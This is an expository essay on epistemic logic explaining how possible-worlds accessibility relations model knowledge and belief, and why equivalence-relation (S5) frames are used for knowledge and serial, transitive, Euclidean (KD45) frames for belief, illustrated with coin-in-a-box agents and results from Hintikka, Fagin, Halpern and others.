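# Evidence relations between possible worlds: why S5 frames suit knowledge and KD45 frames suit belief

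## How possible worlds represent what an agent knows or believes

Epistemic logic is the branch of philosophical logic that studies knowledge and belief. It covers general questions such as whether anyone can know something false, or whether people who know something always know that they know it. Since the 1960s most logicians have approached these questions through possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. An agent's evidence rules out some worlds, and the agent knows whatever is true in all the worlds that remain. Schwarz, in the *Epistemic Logic* chapter of *Logic 2*, gives the example of a crime whose suspects are the butler, the cook and the gardener. When a credible witness says the gardener was out of town, this rules out the worlds in which the gardener did it, and the investigators know that the culprit is the butler or the cook.

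Possible worlds represent belief in the same way, except that a believer may have ruled out the actual world. The usual systems are S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief, which differ in how evidence links worlds to one another.

### A coin, two worlds and four agents

A coin lies in a closed box. It shows heads in world h and tails in world t. Each world specifies only what the example needs, which is the side facing up and what the agent's experience is like. A proposition is the set of worlds where it is true, so two worlds give four propositions: {h}, that the coin shows heads; {t}, that it shows tails; {h, t}, which is true whichever side is up; and the empty set, which is true in neither world. Game theorists call such sets events, and *A Model for Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) explains that they often reason with the sets directly, without formal sentences.

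The evidence relation R (textbooks usually say "accessibility relation") holds from a world w to a world v when v is compatible with the agent's evidence at w. R(w) is the set of all such worlds v. Four agents come to the box, each in a separate version of the story.

| Agent | Situation | R(h) | R(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | sees the coin | {h} | {t} |
| Nils | sees nothing | {h, t} | {h, t} |
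| Lena | trusts a lamp on the lid that is stuck on "heads" | {h} | {h} |
| Hal | sees the coin properly in h; in t gets a muddled glimpse, without noticing that it is muddled | {h} | {h, t} |

The relation has a direction. For Hal, h is open from t, but not the other way round. A world can also belong in the model without being open from any world. Lena's evidence never leaves t open, but the model must include t because it is the world in which she is wrong.

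### The truth rule

Kp means "the agent knows p" and Bp means "the agent believes p". Kp is true at w exactly when p is true at every world in R(w), or, in terms of sets, when R(w) is a subset of p. The rule for Bp is the same, but it uses a different relation with a different interpretation. Mp means that p is compatible with what the agent knows. It abbreviates "not K not-p" and is true at w when p is true in at least one member of R(w).

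The idea behind the rule comes from the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. His basic assumption in 1969, which he described as "slightly oversimplified", was that ascribing an attitude to someone means dividing the possible worlds into those in accordance with the attitude and those incompatible with it. Rendsvig, Symons and Wang (2023), in *Notes to Epistemic Logic*, also quote his 2007 remark that the same division for knowledge "is all we need for most of epistemic logic".

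Under this rule, Nils does not know at h that the coin shows heads, although it does, because R(h) is {h, t} and "heads" is false at t. At t, Lena falsely believes that the coin shows heads, because R(t) is {h} and "heads" is true at h.

The same rule applies to nested sentences, because Kp is true at some worlds and not at others and so is itself a proposition. Let p be "the coin shows heads". For Hal, Kp is true at h, where only h is open, and false at t, where both h and t are open, so Kp is the set {h}. KKp is then true wherever R(w) is a subset of {h}, which is again only at h. So in h Hal knows that the coin shows heads, and he knows that he knows it. In t he does not know p, and he does not know that he doesn't. "Not Kp" is the set {t}, but R(t) also contains h, so K not-Kp is false at t. Hal's evidence in t does not rule out h, where he would know p.

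Larger examples work in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who can hear her yard but not see it. A hen, if there is one, always clucks, and a dog, if there is one, never barks. These two yes-or-no facts give four worlds. Suppose there is a hen and no dog. Zoe's evidence then leaves two worlds open, hen with dog and hen without dog. She knows there is a hen but does not know whether there is a dog. Since her evidence would be the same in both open worlds, she also knows that she does not know about the dog. Hal in t lacks this kind of knowledge of his own ignorance. With n such facts there can be 2ⁿ worlds.

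### Frames, models and validity

So far p has meant "the coin shows heads". A logic of knowledge should not depend on what p means, so logicians separate the structure of the evidence from its subject matter. A frame is a set of worlds with a relation R on it. A model is a frame plus a valuation, which specifies the worlds at which each atomic sentence is true. A sentence is true or false at a particular world in a particular model. Validity, as used here, is a relation between sentences and frames. A sentence is valid on a frame if it is true at every world under every valuation.

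On Lena's frame, the conditional "if Lena believes p, then p" is true throughout three of the four possible models, but it is not valid on the frame. The frame has two worlds, h and t, so there are four ways to assign truth values to p, each giving one model. If p is true at both worlds, the conditional holds at both. If p is true at neither world, or only at t, Lena does not believe p at either world, so the conditional holds trivially. If p is true only at h, she believes p at both worlds, but p is false at t, so the conditional fails there.

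A logic of knowledge should not be read off a single frame, because some sentences are valid on a frame only because of its particular structure or size. On Vera's frame (the identity frame, where each world leaves open only itself), "if p, then Kp" is valid, so she knows every truth. That should not be a law of knowledge, and it fails on Nils's frame (the universal frame, where every world leaves open every world). The number of worlds matters too. Suppose three things are each compatible with what someone knows: p together with q, p without q, and not-p. That takes three open worlds, so "nobody is ever in that position" is valid on every two-world frame, but only because such a frame has too few worlds.

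The remedy is to take all frames, of any size, whose relation R meets a chosen condition. The sentences valid on every one of these frames make up the logic of that class. Enlarging the class can remove sentences from the logic but never add any. The condition on R is philosophically important because it describes a kind of agent, and the logic contains what holds of every agent of that kind.

S5 is the logic of frames whose relation is an equivalence relation, which sorts the worlds into separate groups and links each world to every member of its own group and to nothing else. Vera's frame has two such groups and Nils's has one. KD45 is the logic of frames whose relation is serial, transitive and Euclidean. The worlds again fall into groups, and all the worlds in a group link to the same members of it, which may be only some of them but must include at least one. In Lena's frame, h and t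 form one group, and both link to h alone. Hal's frame is neither an S5 frame nor a KD45 frame.

Both logics can also be defined by axioms and rules of inference, as sets of provable sentences. *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) presents the theorem that connects the two definitions. Every sentence provable in S5 is valid on the matching class of frames (soundness), and every sentence valid on that class is provable in S5 (completeness). The same holds for KD45 and its class of frames. We can therefore argue using either evidence relations or axioms, whichever is clearer, and the result will hold for both.

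### Logical omniscience

Two principles hold on every frame, whatever R is like. First, if an agent knows p and knows that if p then q, it also knows q, because q is true at every world in R(w) where both of those are true, and both are true throughout R(w). Second, if a sentence is true at every world of a model, the agent knows it at every world, because it is true throughout every R(w). Together, these principles imply that the agent knows every logical truth and every logical consequence of what it knows, which philosophers call logical omniscience. Both principles apply to belief as much as to knowledge, and Fagin and colleagues describe them as apparently forced by the possible-worlds approach itself.

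The results can be absurd. As van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out, someone who knows today's date, the day of the week and the rules of the calendar must also know on which day of the week 26 July 5018 will fall. Cryptography relies on people not knowing everything that follows from what they know, since a large number determines its own prime factors. The problem arises from treating propositions as sets of worlds. "Two and two make four" and the most obscure theorem of arithmetic are both true in every world, so they are the same set, and no relation R can let an agent know the first but not the second.

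In *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), Hintikka granted that we can't infer that a person knows q merely because q follows from something they know, since they may fail to see that it follows. He proposed instead calling q "defensible" given what the person knows, and its denial "indefensible". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics objected that this applies a term of blame to a proposition, when the shortcoming lies in the thinker's limited capacities.

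The reply that has lasted better is that K stands for implicit knowledge. On this reading, which Schwarz states, Kp means that p follows from things the agent knows, whether or not the agent has noticed. Closure under logical consequence is then close to a definition rather than a false claim about human reasoning.

Implicit knowledge and belief are less closely connected with what people do than ordinary knowledge and belief are. Fagin and colleagues illustrate this with the muddy children puzzle, in which children have to work out from one another's answers whether their own foreheads are muddy. A slow child may have enough information to settle the matter and still be unable to answer, because answering requires actually making the deduction. The term "implicit belief" also fits real people less well than "implicit knowledge" does, because people contradict themselves without believing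 everything. A person with two contradictory beliefs would implicitly believe everything, since no world is compatible with both beliefs and every proposition is true throughout an empty set of worlds.

Other logicians changed the models. In 1978, Hintikka allowed "impossible" worlds, where contradictions may hold and which an agent may not recognise as impossible. In 1987, Fagin and Halpern kept the truth rule for implicit knowledge and added awareness, so that an agent explicitly knows p only if it implicitly knows p and is aware of p. These changes are important for a theory of human thought but matter less for the choice between S5 and KD45, because logical omniscience comes from the truth rule, which both logics share, and an objection to omniscience therefore applies equally to both.

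### From von Wright to the textbooks

Ralph Strode wrote down a general system of rules for reasoning about knowledge in 1387, but the modern subject is usually dated from Georg Henrik von Wright's *An Essay in Modal Logic* (1951). Modal logic is the logic of notions such as necessity and possibility, and von Wright included knowledge among them. In *Deontic Logic*, a paper from the same year, he listed three "epistemic modes", the verified, the undecided and the falsified, and remarked that logicians had not yet treated them to any great extent. He also denied that logic guarantees that tautologies are verified, because a proposition can be a tautology without anyone knowing it. He thus rejected logical omniscience before the possible-worlds models that entail it were in use.

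Those models took shape over the following decade. Rudolf Carnap had suggested in the 1940s that possible worlds could give the meaning of modal words, and several people developed the idea independently. Hintikka's 1962 book applied it to knowledge and belief, though it used partial descriptions of worlds instead of worlds themselves. Kripke's *Semantical Analysis of Modal Logic I* (1963) introduced the now standard form, which consists of a set of worlds, a relation R, and the rule that "necessarily B" is true at a world when B is true at every world to which R links it. Replacing "necessarily" with "the agent knows" gives the truth rule for K.

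The pairing of S5 with knowledge and KD45 with belief came later, and largely from outside philosophy. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann modelled an agent's information as a partition, which divides the worlds into non-overlapping cells and so amounts to an equivalence relation. Computer scientists took up the same idea in the 1980s because it suited their systems. A processor that can read only some variables cannot tell two states apart exactly when those variables have the same values in both. Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi used S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief in their 1995 textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge*, as have many others. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues still report the S5 axioms as the so-called properties of knowledge, but call all of them idealisations. Hintikka would have rejected both halves of the pairing. He denied that people who do not know something always know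 that they do not, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places him nearest to two weaker logics that leave this principle out, S4 for knowledge and KD4 for belief.

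## What it means for evidence to connect two worlds

A world v can be "compatible with the agent's evidence" at w in at least four senses, which can give different relations between worlds. Lena's case separates some of these senses because her lamp is stuck, so her experience and belief are the same whichever side of the coin is up.

| "v is open from w" means | Lena's R(h) | Lena's R(t) | What R must be |
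|---|---|---|---|
| the agent has the same evidence in w and v | {h, t} | {h, t} | an equivalence relation |
| everything the agent knows at w is true at v | {h, t} | {h, t} | reflexive |
| everything the agent believes at w is true at v | {h} | {h} | anything |
| v is compatible with the content of the evidence at w | {h} | {h} | reflexive if evidence must be true, otherwise anything |

The second row depends on the assumption that Lena does not know the coin shows heads even when it does, because the lamp would have shown "heads" anyway. The fourth row depends on the assumption that the content of her evidence is what the lamp indicates, namely heads. The last column follows from the meaning of the relation alone, without any axiom for knowledge or belief.

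### Having the same evidence

Let f(w) be all the evidence the agent has in world w. The same-evidence relation E holds from w to v exactly when f(w) = f(v), and any relation of this form is an equivalence relation. It is reflexive because f(w) = f(w). It is symmetric because if f(w) = f(v), then f(v) = f(w). It is transitive because if f(w) = f(v) and f(v) = f(u), then f(w) = f(u).

Conversely, every equivalence relation has this form. Given an equivalence relation E, let f(w) be E(w), the set of worlds to which E links w. We show that E links w to v exactly when E(w) = E(v). Suppose first that E links w to v. If u is in E(v), then E links v to u, so by transitivity it links w to u. Therefore E(w) contains E(v). By symmetry E also links v to w, so the same argument shows that E(v) contains E(w), and the two sets are equal. Now suppose that E(w) = E(v). By reflexivity v is in E(v), so it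 is also in E(w), and E links w to v.

E(w) is the cell of w. The proof holds whether f(w) is an experience, a hand of cards, the contents of a computer's memory or anything else. But it rules out some patterns of evidence. No f produces Hal's relation, in which h is open from t but t is not open from h. If f(h) = f(t), each world is open from the other, and if not, each leaves open only itself. Anyone who thinks someone like Hal is possible must therefore reject this reading of R, whatever they count as evidence.

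The sameness also has to be exact. If a person cannot feel differences of less than one degree, a room at 20.0 degrees feels the same to them as one at 20.6, and the room at 20.6 feels the same as one at 21.2, but the first feels different from the third. Williamson's case against S5 starts from this kind of inexact perception.

In Zoe's case, f(w) is what she hears from her yard in world w. She hears clucking in the two worlds with a hen and silence in the two without, so f divides the worlds into two cells. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues for reflexivity and symmetry from the idea of telling worlds apart. No information distinguishes a world from itself, and if Zoe cannot tell w from v, she cannot tell v from w. It then adds transitivity as a further requirement. If we define the relation by what Zoe hears, it is transitive without a separate requirement, because two worlds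 that sound exactly like a third also sound exactly like each other.

Economists usually start from the cells. Aumann, in *Interactive epistemology I* (1999), takes the cell containing a world to be the set of worlds the agent cannot distinguish from it. This makes knowledge easy to calculate, since the agent knows p in every cell that lies inside p, and nowhere else. "There is a hen or a dog" is true in three of Zoe's four worlds. Those three include the whole clucking cell but only half of the silent one, so she knows it exactly when there is a hen.

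Computer scientists use the same construction for networks of processors. In Halpern and Moses's *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* (1990), a world, or "point", is a complete execution of the system together with a time. Each processor has a "view" at each point, which may depend only on what it has observed so far, and it implicitly knows whatever is true at every point where it has the same view. The paper shows that this knowledge obeys S5 for any choice of view, because having the same view is an equivalence relation. The choice affects only how much a processor knows. If its view is its complete history, then at four o'clock it knows that it once knew its clock showed three. If its view is only its current local state (roughly, the values it now stores), two histories can lead to the same state, and the processor then can't tell which occurred. Even a processor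 whose view never changes knows whatever holds at all points of the system.

Misleading evidence is compatible with all this, but it leaves agents knowing less. Engineers call a processor byzantine if it may depart from its protocol in any way, and some byzantine processors also hold false records of what happened to them. *Communication Modalities* (2024) describes a framework in which the environment can write fake events into a processor's local state. Knowledge still obeys S5 in this framework, but for every point there is another at which the processor's local state is the same and every event recorded in it is fake. Even a correct processor therefore cannot know that a particular event took place. According to *A Logic for Repair and State Recovery in Byzantine Fault-tolerant Multi-agent Systems* (2024), knowledge is so often unachievable in such systems that researchers have introduced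 a weaker notion called hope. Similarly, Lena does not know that the coin shows heads even in h, because the lamp looks the same in both worlds.

S5 also depends on counting all of the evidence at once. Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Attainable Knowledge*, represent each piece of evidence as an equivalence relation. Two worlds are then indistinguishable only if every piece of evidence is the same in both. This combined relation is also an equivalence relation, so knowledge based on all the evidence obeys S5. If knowledge has to rest on finitely many pieces, negative introspection fails and the logic is S4. Suppose a hotel has infinitely many rooms, and we can learn about it only by opening doors. If a room is vacant, opening its door is enough to show that the hotel has a vacancy. If the hotel is full, we cannot come to know that it has a vacancy, because that is false. But we cannot come to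 know this limitation either, because after we open any finite number of doors, some unopened room might still be vacant, and opening its door would show us the vacancy.

### Everything the agent knows

On the reading that Pacuit (2012), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, calls the most neutral, v is open from w if everything the agent knows at w is true at v. Nobody can know something false, so everything the agent knows at w is true at w, and the relation is therefore reflexive.

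Reflexivity is the only property that follows. For any reflexive relation R, we can imagine an agent who knows p at w exactly when p is true throughout R(w). Everything this agent knows at w is true at w, because w is in R(w). One of the propositions it knows at w is the set R(w) itself, so the worlds where everything it knows at w is true are exactly the worlds in R(w). Any reflexive relation, including Hal's, can therefore be an evidence relation.

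Hintikka's argument against symmetry uses a stricter version of this reading. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, he counts v as an alternative to w only if the agent knows at least as much at v as at w. A world where the agent has learned something more is then an alternative to the present one, but not the other way round. If f(w) is now the set of things the agent knows at w, the relation is "f(w) is included in f(v)". Inclusion is reflexive and transitive but not symmetric, which is why Hintikka's view comes out close to S4. A defender of S5 can reply that Nils knows he has not looked into the box, so a world where he has looked is not compatible with what he knows. The argument therefore works only if people can sometimes fail to know that they lack a piece of knowledge, which the defender of S5 denies.

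Samet (1990) reached a related result in economics. He built each world out of propositions, including propositions about what agents know, and derived the agents' information structure from those propositions. When agents are ignorant of their own ignorance, as Hal is at t, the structure is not a partition.

### Recording knowledge and explaining it

If we define the open worlds as those where everything the agent knows is true, we can use the model to represent what the agent knows and work out what follows from it. We can't use it to explain why the agent has that knowledge, because we had to know what the agent knows to define the relation. Pacuit contrasts this with substantive uses, which define the relation in more basic terms, such as the sameness of experience and memory that David Lewis uses in his theory of knowledge. A substantive definition explains more, but it can also be wrong.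 If we define Lena's relation by sameness of experience, we must say that she does not know the coin shows heads in h, and a philosopher with another theory of knowledge might disagree.

Holliday (2018), in *Epistemic Logic and Epistemology*, points out that symmetry is plausible for sameness of experience but questionable for compatibility with what the agent knows. An argument for S5 that starts from indistinguishable worlds therefore needs the further premise that people know a proposition exactly when it is true in every world they cannot distinguish from their own.

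Holliday also argues that even the recording use is not completely neutral. If p is false at some open world, the agent does not know p, by definition. But if p is true at every open world, the definition does not guarantee that the agent knows p. Some philosophers think a birdwatcher can know that a bird is a robin without knowing that it is not a perfect mechanical replica. The bird is a real robin in every world where everything she knows is true, so the truth rule implies that she also knows it is not a replica. If these philosophers are right, we can still define R, but the truth rule is false.

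In simple cases the two uses give the same relation. *A Model for Knowledge* describes a game in which two players each hold one of three cards, A, B and C, and the remaining card lies face down. If a player holds A, her evidence is the same in only the two deals where she holds A, and these are also the only deals in which everything she knows is true.

### Everything the agent believes

For belief, even reflexivity can fail. Lena's belief is false at t, so t is not open from itself. The construction used for knowledge now works for any relation R, giving an agent who believes p at w exactly when p is true throughout R(w). R(w) need not contain w, since the agent's beliefs may be false, and it may even be empty, since they may contradict one another. Any condition on R must therefore come from a claim about how people form beliefs, or how they should.

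Textbooks often describe the open worlds as those the agent "considers possible", a description that suits belief better than knowledge. Holliday's example is a spymaster who has trusted a spy for years and does not consider it possible that the spy has defected. If the worlds he considers possible determined his knowledge, he would know that the spy has not defected, but trusting the spy is not enough for him to know this.

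*A Model for Knowledge* argues that an agent's relation is an equivalence relation whenever the agent's information determines which worlds it considers possible. This is true if the agent, like the card players, considers possible exactly the worlds where its information is the same. Lena's information also determines which worlds she considers possible, but her relation is not reflexive. Her information is the same in h and t, and in both she considers only h possible, so in t she does not consider t possible.

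### The content of the evidence

We can also define C(w) as the set of worlds compatible with the content of the evidence at w, however the agent interprets it, and link w to each world in C(w). If evidence must be true, w is always in C(w), so the relation is reflexive. If evidence can mislead, as the lamp does at t, the relation need not be reflexive.

Bjorndahl and Özgün (2019) point out in *Uncertainty About Evidence* that both conceptions of evidence are in use. In everyday speech, wet grass is evidence of rain, though only an imperfect and defeasible reason to believe that it rained. Many formal theories treat evidence as infallible. In standard Bayesian updating, for example, an agent assigns probability 1 to whatever it has observed. Someone who holds that evidence must be true can say that Lena's evidence is only that the lamp shows "heads", which is true in both worlds and so rules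 out neither.

The relation is an equivalence relation if the evidence is always true and its content always settles what evidence the agent has, so that C(v) = C(w) for every v in C(w). Truth puts w in C(w), so the relation is reflexive. If v is in C(w), then C(v) = C(w), so w is in C(v) and the relation is symmetric. Any u in C(v) is then also in C(w), so the relation is transitive. Truth alone does not guarantee symmetry. Hal's evidence is true in both worlds, but his relation is not symmetric because his evidence at t leaves open a world where his evidence is different. Lena's evidence settles what evidence she has, but it is not always true.

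### Uncertainty about what the evidence entails

In Bjorndahl and Özgün's models, someone can know exactly which evidence they have without knowing what follows from it. For example, a person may see that an instrument reads 11.1 but not know its margin of error, or even what it measures. An evidence state e has an interpretation I(w) at each world w, the set of worlds that e leaves open at w. The correct interpretation always includes the actual world, so the evidence is never false, though the agent may misunderstand it.

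The evidence entails p at w if p is true throughout I(w). The agent knows p only if p follows on every interpretation, so p must be true throughout the union of all the sets I(v). This union is the same from every world, so knowledge obeys S5. The relation for evidential entailment only has to be reflexive. The evidence entails everything the agent knows, but it may also entail much that the agent does not know. The S5 result assumes that the agent cannot be wrong about which evidence state they are in. Bjorndahl and Özgün consider this plausible once we set sceptical scenarios aside, but the assumption excludes people who misread the display.

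Their main example adapts one of Williamson's. You glance at a clock and the minute hand seems to be somewhere on the right-hand side. If the hand is at c minutes, with c between 0 and 30, your evidence leaves open the positions between c/2 and (c + 30)/2. With the hand at 15, these run from 7.5 to 22.5, which includes 8 but excludes 6. With the hand at 8, they run from 4 to 19, which includes 6. So at 15 your evidence rules out 6 without entailing that it does, and the relation is not transitive. It is not symmetric either, because 15 is open when the hand is at 28, where the range is 14 to 29, but 28 is not open when the hand is at 15. All you know about the hand is what holds over the whole range from 0 to 30, for example that it is not pointing directly left.

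In this model the margin of error depends on where the hand is, which is artificial. A second version adds a parameter μ, between 0 and 1, for the imprecision of the glance, and the interval of open positions is 30μ minutes long. With the hand at 15 and μ at 0.3, the open positions run from 10.5 to 19.5, which excludes 10. But the glance gives no information about μ, so it leaves open a world where the hand is still at 15 and μ is 0.4. There the open positions run from 9 to 21, which includes 10. Transitivity fails even though the hand is at 15 in both worlds, because you do not know how precise your glance was.

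Bjorndahl and Özgün add belief by choosing a non-empty set of worlds from those compatible with e. The agent believes whatever is true in every world in this set. They then consider the requirement that anyone who believes p should also believe that the evidence entails p. Suppose you guess that the hand is between 10 and 20. Your beliefs are compatible with your evidence leaving open positions as low as 5 or as high as 25, so you do not meet the requirement. If you widen your guess to between 5 and 25, the evidence might leave open anything from 2.5 to 27.5, and the problem recurs until the guess covers the whole range from 0 to 30. In the first clock model, you can therefore meet the requirement only by believing nothing about the hand beyond what you know.

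## Factive knowledge and consistent belief as conditions on the relation

The meaning of R can settle some of its properties, but logicians also start from a principle about knowledge or belief and ask which frames make it valid. Factivity, or axiom T, is the principle that whatever the agent knows is true (Kp → p, where the arrow means "if ... then"). Consistency, or axiom D, is the principle that an agent who believes p does not also believe its negation (Bp → not B not-p). T is valid on a frame exactly when R is reflexive, which means that R relates every world to itself. D is valid exactly when R is serial, which means that R relates every world to at least one world.

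The letter D stands for "deontic", as PlanetMath's *modal logic D* explains, because the axiom belongs to the logic of obligation. In that logic, the open worlds are those where everyone does what they ought to do. People break their obligations, so "whatever ought to be so is so" fails, but many logicians keep the principle that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. The usual logic of belief similarly allows false beliefs but rules out believing both a claim and its negation.

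### Factivity and reflexive frames

"Exactly when" covers two claims, and the easier one to prove is that T is valid on every reflexive frame. Take any valuation and any world w where Kp is true. By the truth rule, p is true at every world in R(w). Since R is reflexive, w is one of those worlds, so p is true at w. The same argument works with any sentence in place of p, including sentences about what the agent knows.

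Conversely, suppose that Kp → p is valid on a frame, and let w be any world in it. Validity covers every valuation, so we can choose one that makes p true at exactly the worlds in R(w). Then Kp is true at w, and since Kp → p is valid, p is true at w too. But p is true only at worlds in R(w), so w is in R(w). Since w was arbitrary, R is reflexive.

This choice makes p the strongest proposition the agent knows at w, since everything else the agent knows there follows from it. Pacuit (2012), in *Basic Correspondence Theory*, also gives a second proof, which uses the weakest proposition that works. Suppose w is not in R(w), and let p be true everywhere except at w. Then p is true throughout R(w), so Kp is true at w although p is false there. The agent's evidence has ruled out the way things actually are, so the agent "knows" that things are not that way. For Lena at t, both proofs use the same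 proposition, {h}, because there are only two worlds.

### Factivity by accident

The harder half of the proof depends on being free to choose the valuation. A model has a fixed valuation, which can make instances of T true even though R is not reflexive. Open Logic Project's *Frame Definability* gives a model with one world, where p is true and no worlds are open. Kp → p is true there because p is true. But K not-p → not-p is false, because K not-p is true when no worlds are open, and not-p is false.

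In other models every instance of T is true although the frame is not reflexive. *Completeness and Complexity*, a chapter of the 1995 textbook by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, describes one whose frame has the same structure as Lena's. Suppose our language has a single atomic sentence, "the lamp shows heads", which is true in both worlds. Then every sentence has the same truth value at h as at t, because "not" and "and" preserve this agreement, and so does B, since R(h) and R(t) are the same set. So if Lena believes something at t, it is true at h, the only world she leaves open, and therefore also at t.

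Every belief of Lena's that this language can express is true, but only because the language has no sentence about the one thing she gets wrong. If we add "the coin shows heads", factivity fails at t, although nothing about Lena has changed. The Open Logic Project gives a more extreme case, with two worlds that each leave open only the other. Neither world leaves itself open, yet every instance of T is true as long as the atomic sentences have the same truth values in both worlds.

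Having an attitude that cannot be false is different from having beliefs that all happen to be true, and expressing it requires T to be valid on the frame.

The accidental models do not affect the logic, however. If every instance of T is true in a model, we can make each world accessible from itself without changing the truth value of any sentence. Kp was already true at w only if p was true there, so adding w to R(w) makes no difference. Logicians can therefore use only reflexive models without losing any assignment of truth values that the accidental models allow.

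### Worlds that leave nothing open

Suppose a fifth agent, Dora, looks at a box with two lamps on its lid and trusts both completely. One lamp works and the other is stuck on "heads". In h both lamps show "heads", so R(h) is {h}. In t the working lamp shows "tails" and the stuck one shows "heads". No world fits what both lamps indicate, so R(t) is empty.

Every sentence is true throughout an empty set of worlds, so Dora believes every sentence of the language, including that the coin shows heads, that it shows tails, and that it shows both. Nothing, not even a tautology, is compatible with what she believes.

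If R(w) has a member, however, the agent believes no contradiction at w, since a believed contradiction would have to be true at that member. Seriality is therefore equivalent to the condition that the agent never believes a contradiction.

D is valid on a frame exactly when R is serial. Suppose R is serial and Bp is true at w. Then R(w) contains some world v, and p is true at v. Not-p is therefore false at v, so B not-p is false at w, as D requires. Conversely, suppose D is valid on a frame. If some R(w) were empty, Bp and B not-p would both be true at w, and D would fail there. So no R(w) is empty, which means R is serial.

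The second half of this proof works for any p, so it doesn't depend on the valuation. As Open Logic Project points out, any model in which D is true is therefore serial. Factivity, by contrast, can hold in a model on a non-reflexive frame if the valuation happens to make it true. This is because the consistency of an agent's beliefs at w depends only on whether R(w) has any members, whereas their truth also depends on what is the case at w.

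D rules out believing each of p and not-p, while the demand just described rules out believing the single sentence "p and not-p". The two conditions are equivalent only because the truth rule combines beliefs. If p and not-p are each true throughout R(w), so is their conjunction. Real people can hold two beliefs without combining them. Someone might have one calendar entry for a meeting on Tuesday and another for the same meeting on Wednesday, and believe each when looking at it, without ever believing that the meeting is on both days. Such a person violates D without believing a contradiction, and no relation R can represent that state of mind.

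### Consistent and wrong

Every reflexive relation is serial, since a world related to itself is related to at least one world. The axioms also show that T implies D. If we substitute a contradiction for p, T becomes "if the agent knows a contradiction, the contradiction is true". A contradiction is never true, so the agent does not know one, as D requires. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues therefore describe T as "even stronger" than D.

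The law that all beliefs are true implies the law that beliefs are consistent, because p and not-p cannot both be true. But an instance of the first law for a single sentence does not imply the matching instance of the second. Suppose that at t, Dora believes that the coin shows tails, and it does. "If she believes that it shows tails, then it does" is therefore true at t, but she also believes that it shows heads, so her beliefs are inconsistent.

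Lena's case shows that seriality does not imply reflexivity. Both her worlds leave h open, so her relation is serial, but t does not leave itself open, so it is not reflexive. At t she falsely believes that the coin shows heads, but she does not also believe that it shows tails, so she does not contradict herself. Seriality rules out contradictory beliefs but allows false ones. On the frame where each world leaves open only the other, an agent is consistent but wrong about the coin in both worlds.

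Consistency limits error in one respect, at least for agents who also satisfy the introspection axioms 4 and 5. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) compares K (the logic of all frames), KD (the logic of serial frames), KD45 and S5 to separate the effects of consistency from those of introspection. It shows that, in KD45, any sentence an agent can believe is a sentence it could believe truly. Suppose the agent believes some sentence at w. By seriality there is an open world v, and the sentence is true at v. Axioms 4 and 5 ensure that the agent has the same beliefs at v as at w, so it believes the sentence truly at v. For Lena at t, this world is h.

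The argument needs both ingredients. Without seriality, an agent can believe a contradiction, which is true at no world. With seriality alone, the agent can still believe "it is raining and I don't believe that it is raining". For example, suppose w leaves open only v, v leaves open only u, u leaves open only itself, and it rains only at v. At v it is raining and the agent does not believe it, so at w the agent believes the sentence. But nobody can believe that sentence truly, because anyone who believes it believes that it is raining, which makes the second half false.

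### Knowing without being able to check

Factivity guarantees that what agents know is true, but it does not let them tell whether their evidence is good. Schwarz's *Logic 2* compares the ordinary world, where we know that we have hands, with a world where we are handless brains in a vat having the same experiences. The vat world is not open from the ordinary world, because it is incompatible with our knowledge that we have hands. The ordinary world is open from the vat world, because it is compatible with the little we know there. The vat world is also open from itself. This is the same relation as Hal's, with the vat world in place of t. It is reflexive, so T is valid.

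In the vat, the victim does not know that it has hands, because it has none. But it does not know that it lacks this knowledge, because it cannot rule out the ordinary world, where it would know that it has hands. The victim does know the relevant instance of factivity, "If I know that I have hands, then I have hands", because this is true at every world, including every world open to the victim. To conclude anything about its hands from this, it would first have to establish that it knows that it has hands.

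Schwarz uses these cases to argue against symmetry, but a defender of S5 would describe them differently. If worlds with the same experiences are always accessible from each other, then a person in either world doesn't know that they have hands, and knows that they don't know it. But they still can't tell which world they are in, so they can't tell whether their experiences are misleading. Factivity doesn't solve this problem, whether or not the relation is symmetric.

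The problem also arises in everyday life. Suppose p is true, but someone has misleading evidence against it and believes that she knows not-p. Because not-p is false, T implies that she does not know it, but T does not imply that she can find this out. If her beliefs are consistent, she does not also believe that she fails to know not-p. Assuming that people know only what they believe, she therefore does not know that she fails to know it.

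Factivity also does not require an agent to know much. An agent can avoid false knowledge by treating every world as possible. Nils's relation, for example, is reflexive, but he does not know which side of the coin is up.

### Why truth separates knowledge from belief

*Completeness and Complexity* describes a father, Fred, who refuses to consider it possible that his son Harry takes illegal drugs, although nothing in Fred's information rules it out. Harry is drug-free in every world Fred considers possible, so Fred may claim to "know" that Harry is drug-free. If Harry does take drugs, Fred does not consider the actual world possible, so his relation is not reflexive. According to the chapter, philosophers would say that Fred believes Harry is drug-free but does not know it. A logic for Fred's attitude should therefore drop T, and at least some philosophers would replace it with D.

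Ordinary speech supports the view that people can believe falsehoods but can't know them. When we learn that Harry takes drugs, we stop saying that Fred knew he didn't, but we still say that Fred believed he didn't. Medieval logicians discussed the principle that whatever someone knows is true, now called T. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hintikka and Fagin et al. both treat the failure of T for belief as the defining difference between knowledge and belief.

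In the usual systems, knowledge differs from belief in being factive, so replacing D (consistency) with T (factivity) in KD45 gives S5. Both systems include the introspection axioms, and knowledge, like belief, is consistent. *Hypergraph Semantics for Doxastic Logics* (2025) still pairs S5 with knowledge and KD45 with belief, and it notes that leaving out D gives a weaker logic of belief. That logic allows for agents with inconsistent beliefs, such as Dora, but it makes them believe everything.

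It does not follow that knowledge is just true belief. We can turn any belief relation into a relation for true belief by adding w to each R(w). The agent then has a true belief that p exactly when p is true throughout the enlarged set. For Lena this gives {h} at h and {h, t} at t, which is Hal's relation and not an equivalence relation. Treating knowledge as true belief would also mean that in h she knows that the coin shows heads, although the lamp would have shown "heads" either way. *On Definability in Multimodal Logic* gives the general result: when belief obeys KD45, we can define knowledge as true belief if knowledge obeys S4, but no definition in terms of belief works if knowledge obeys S5.

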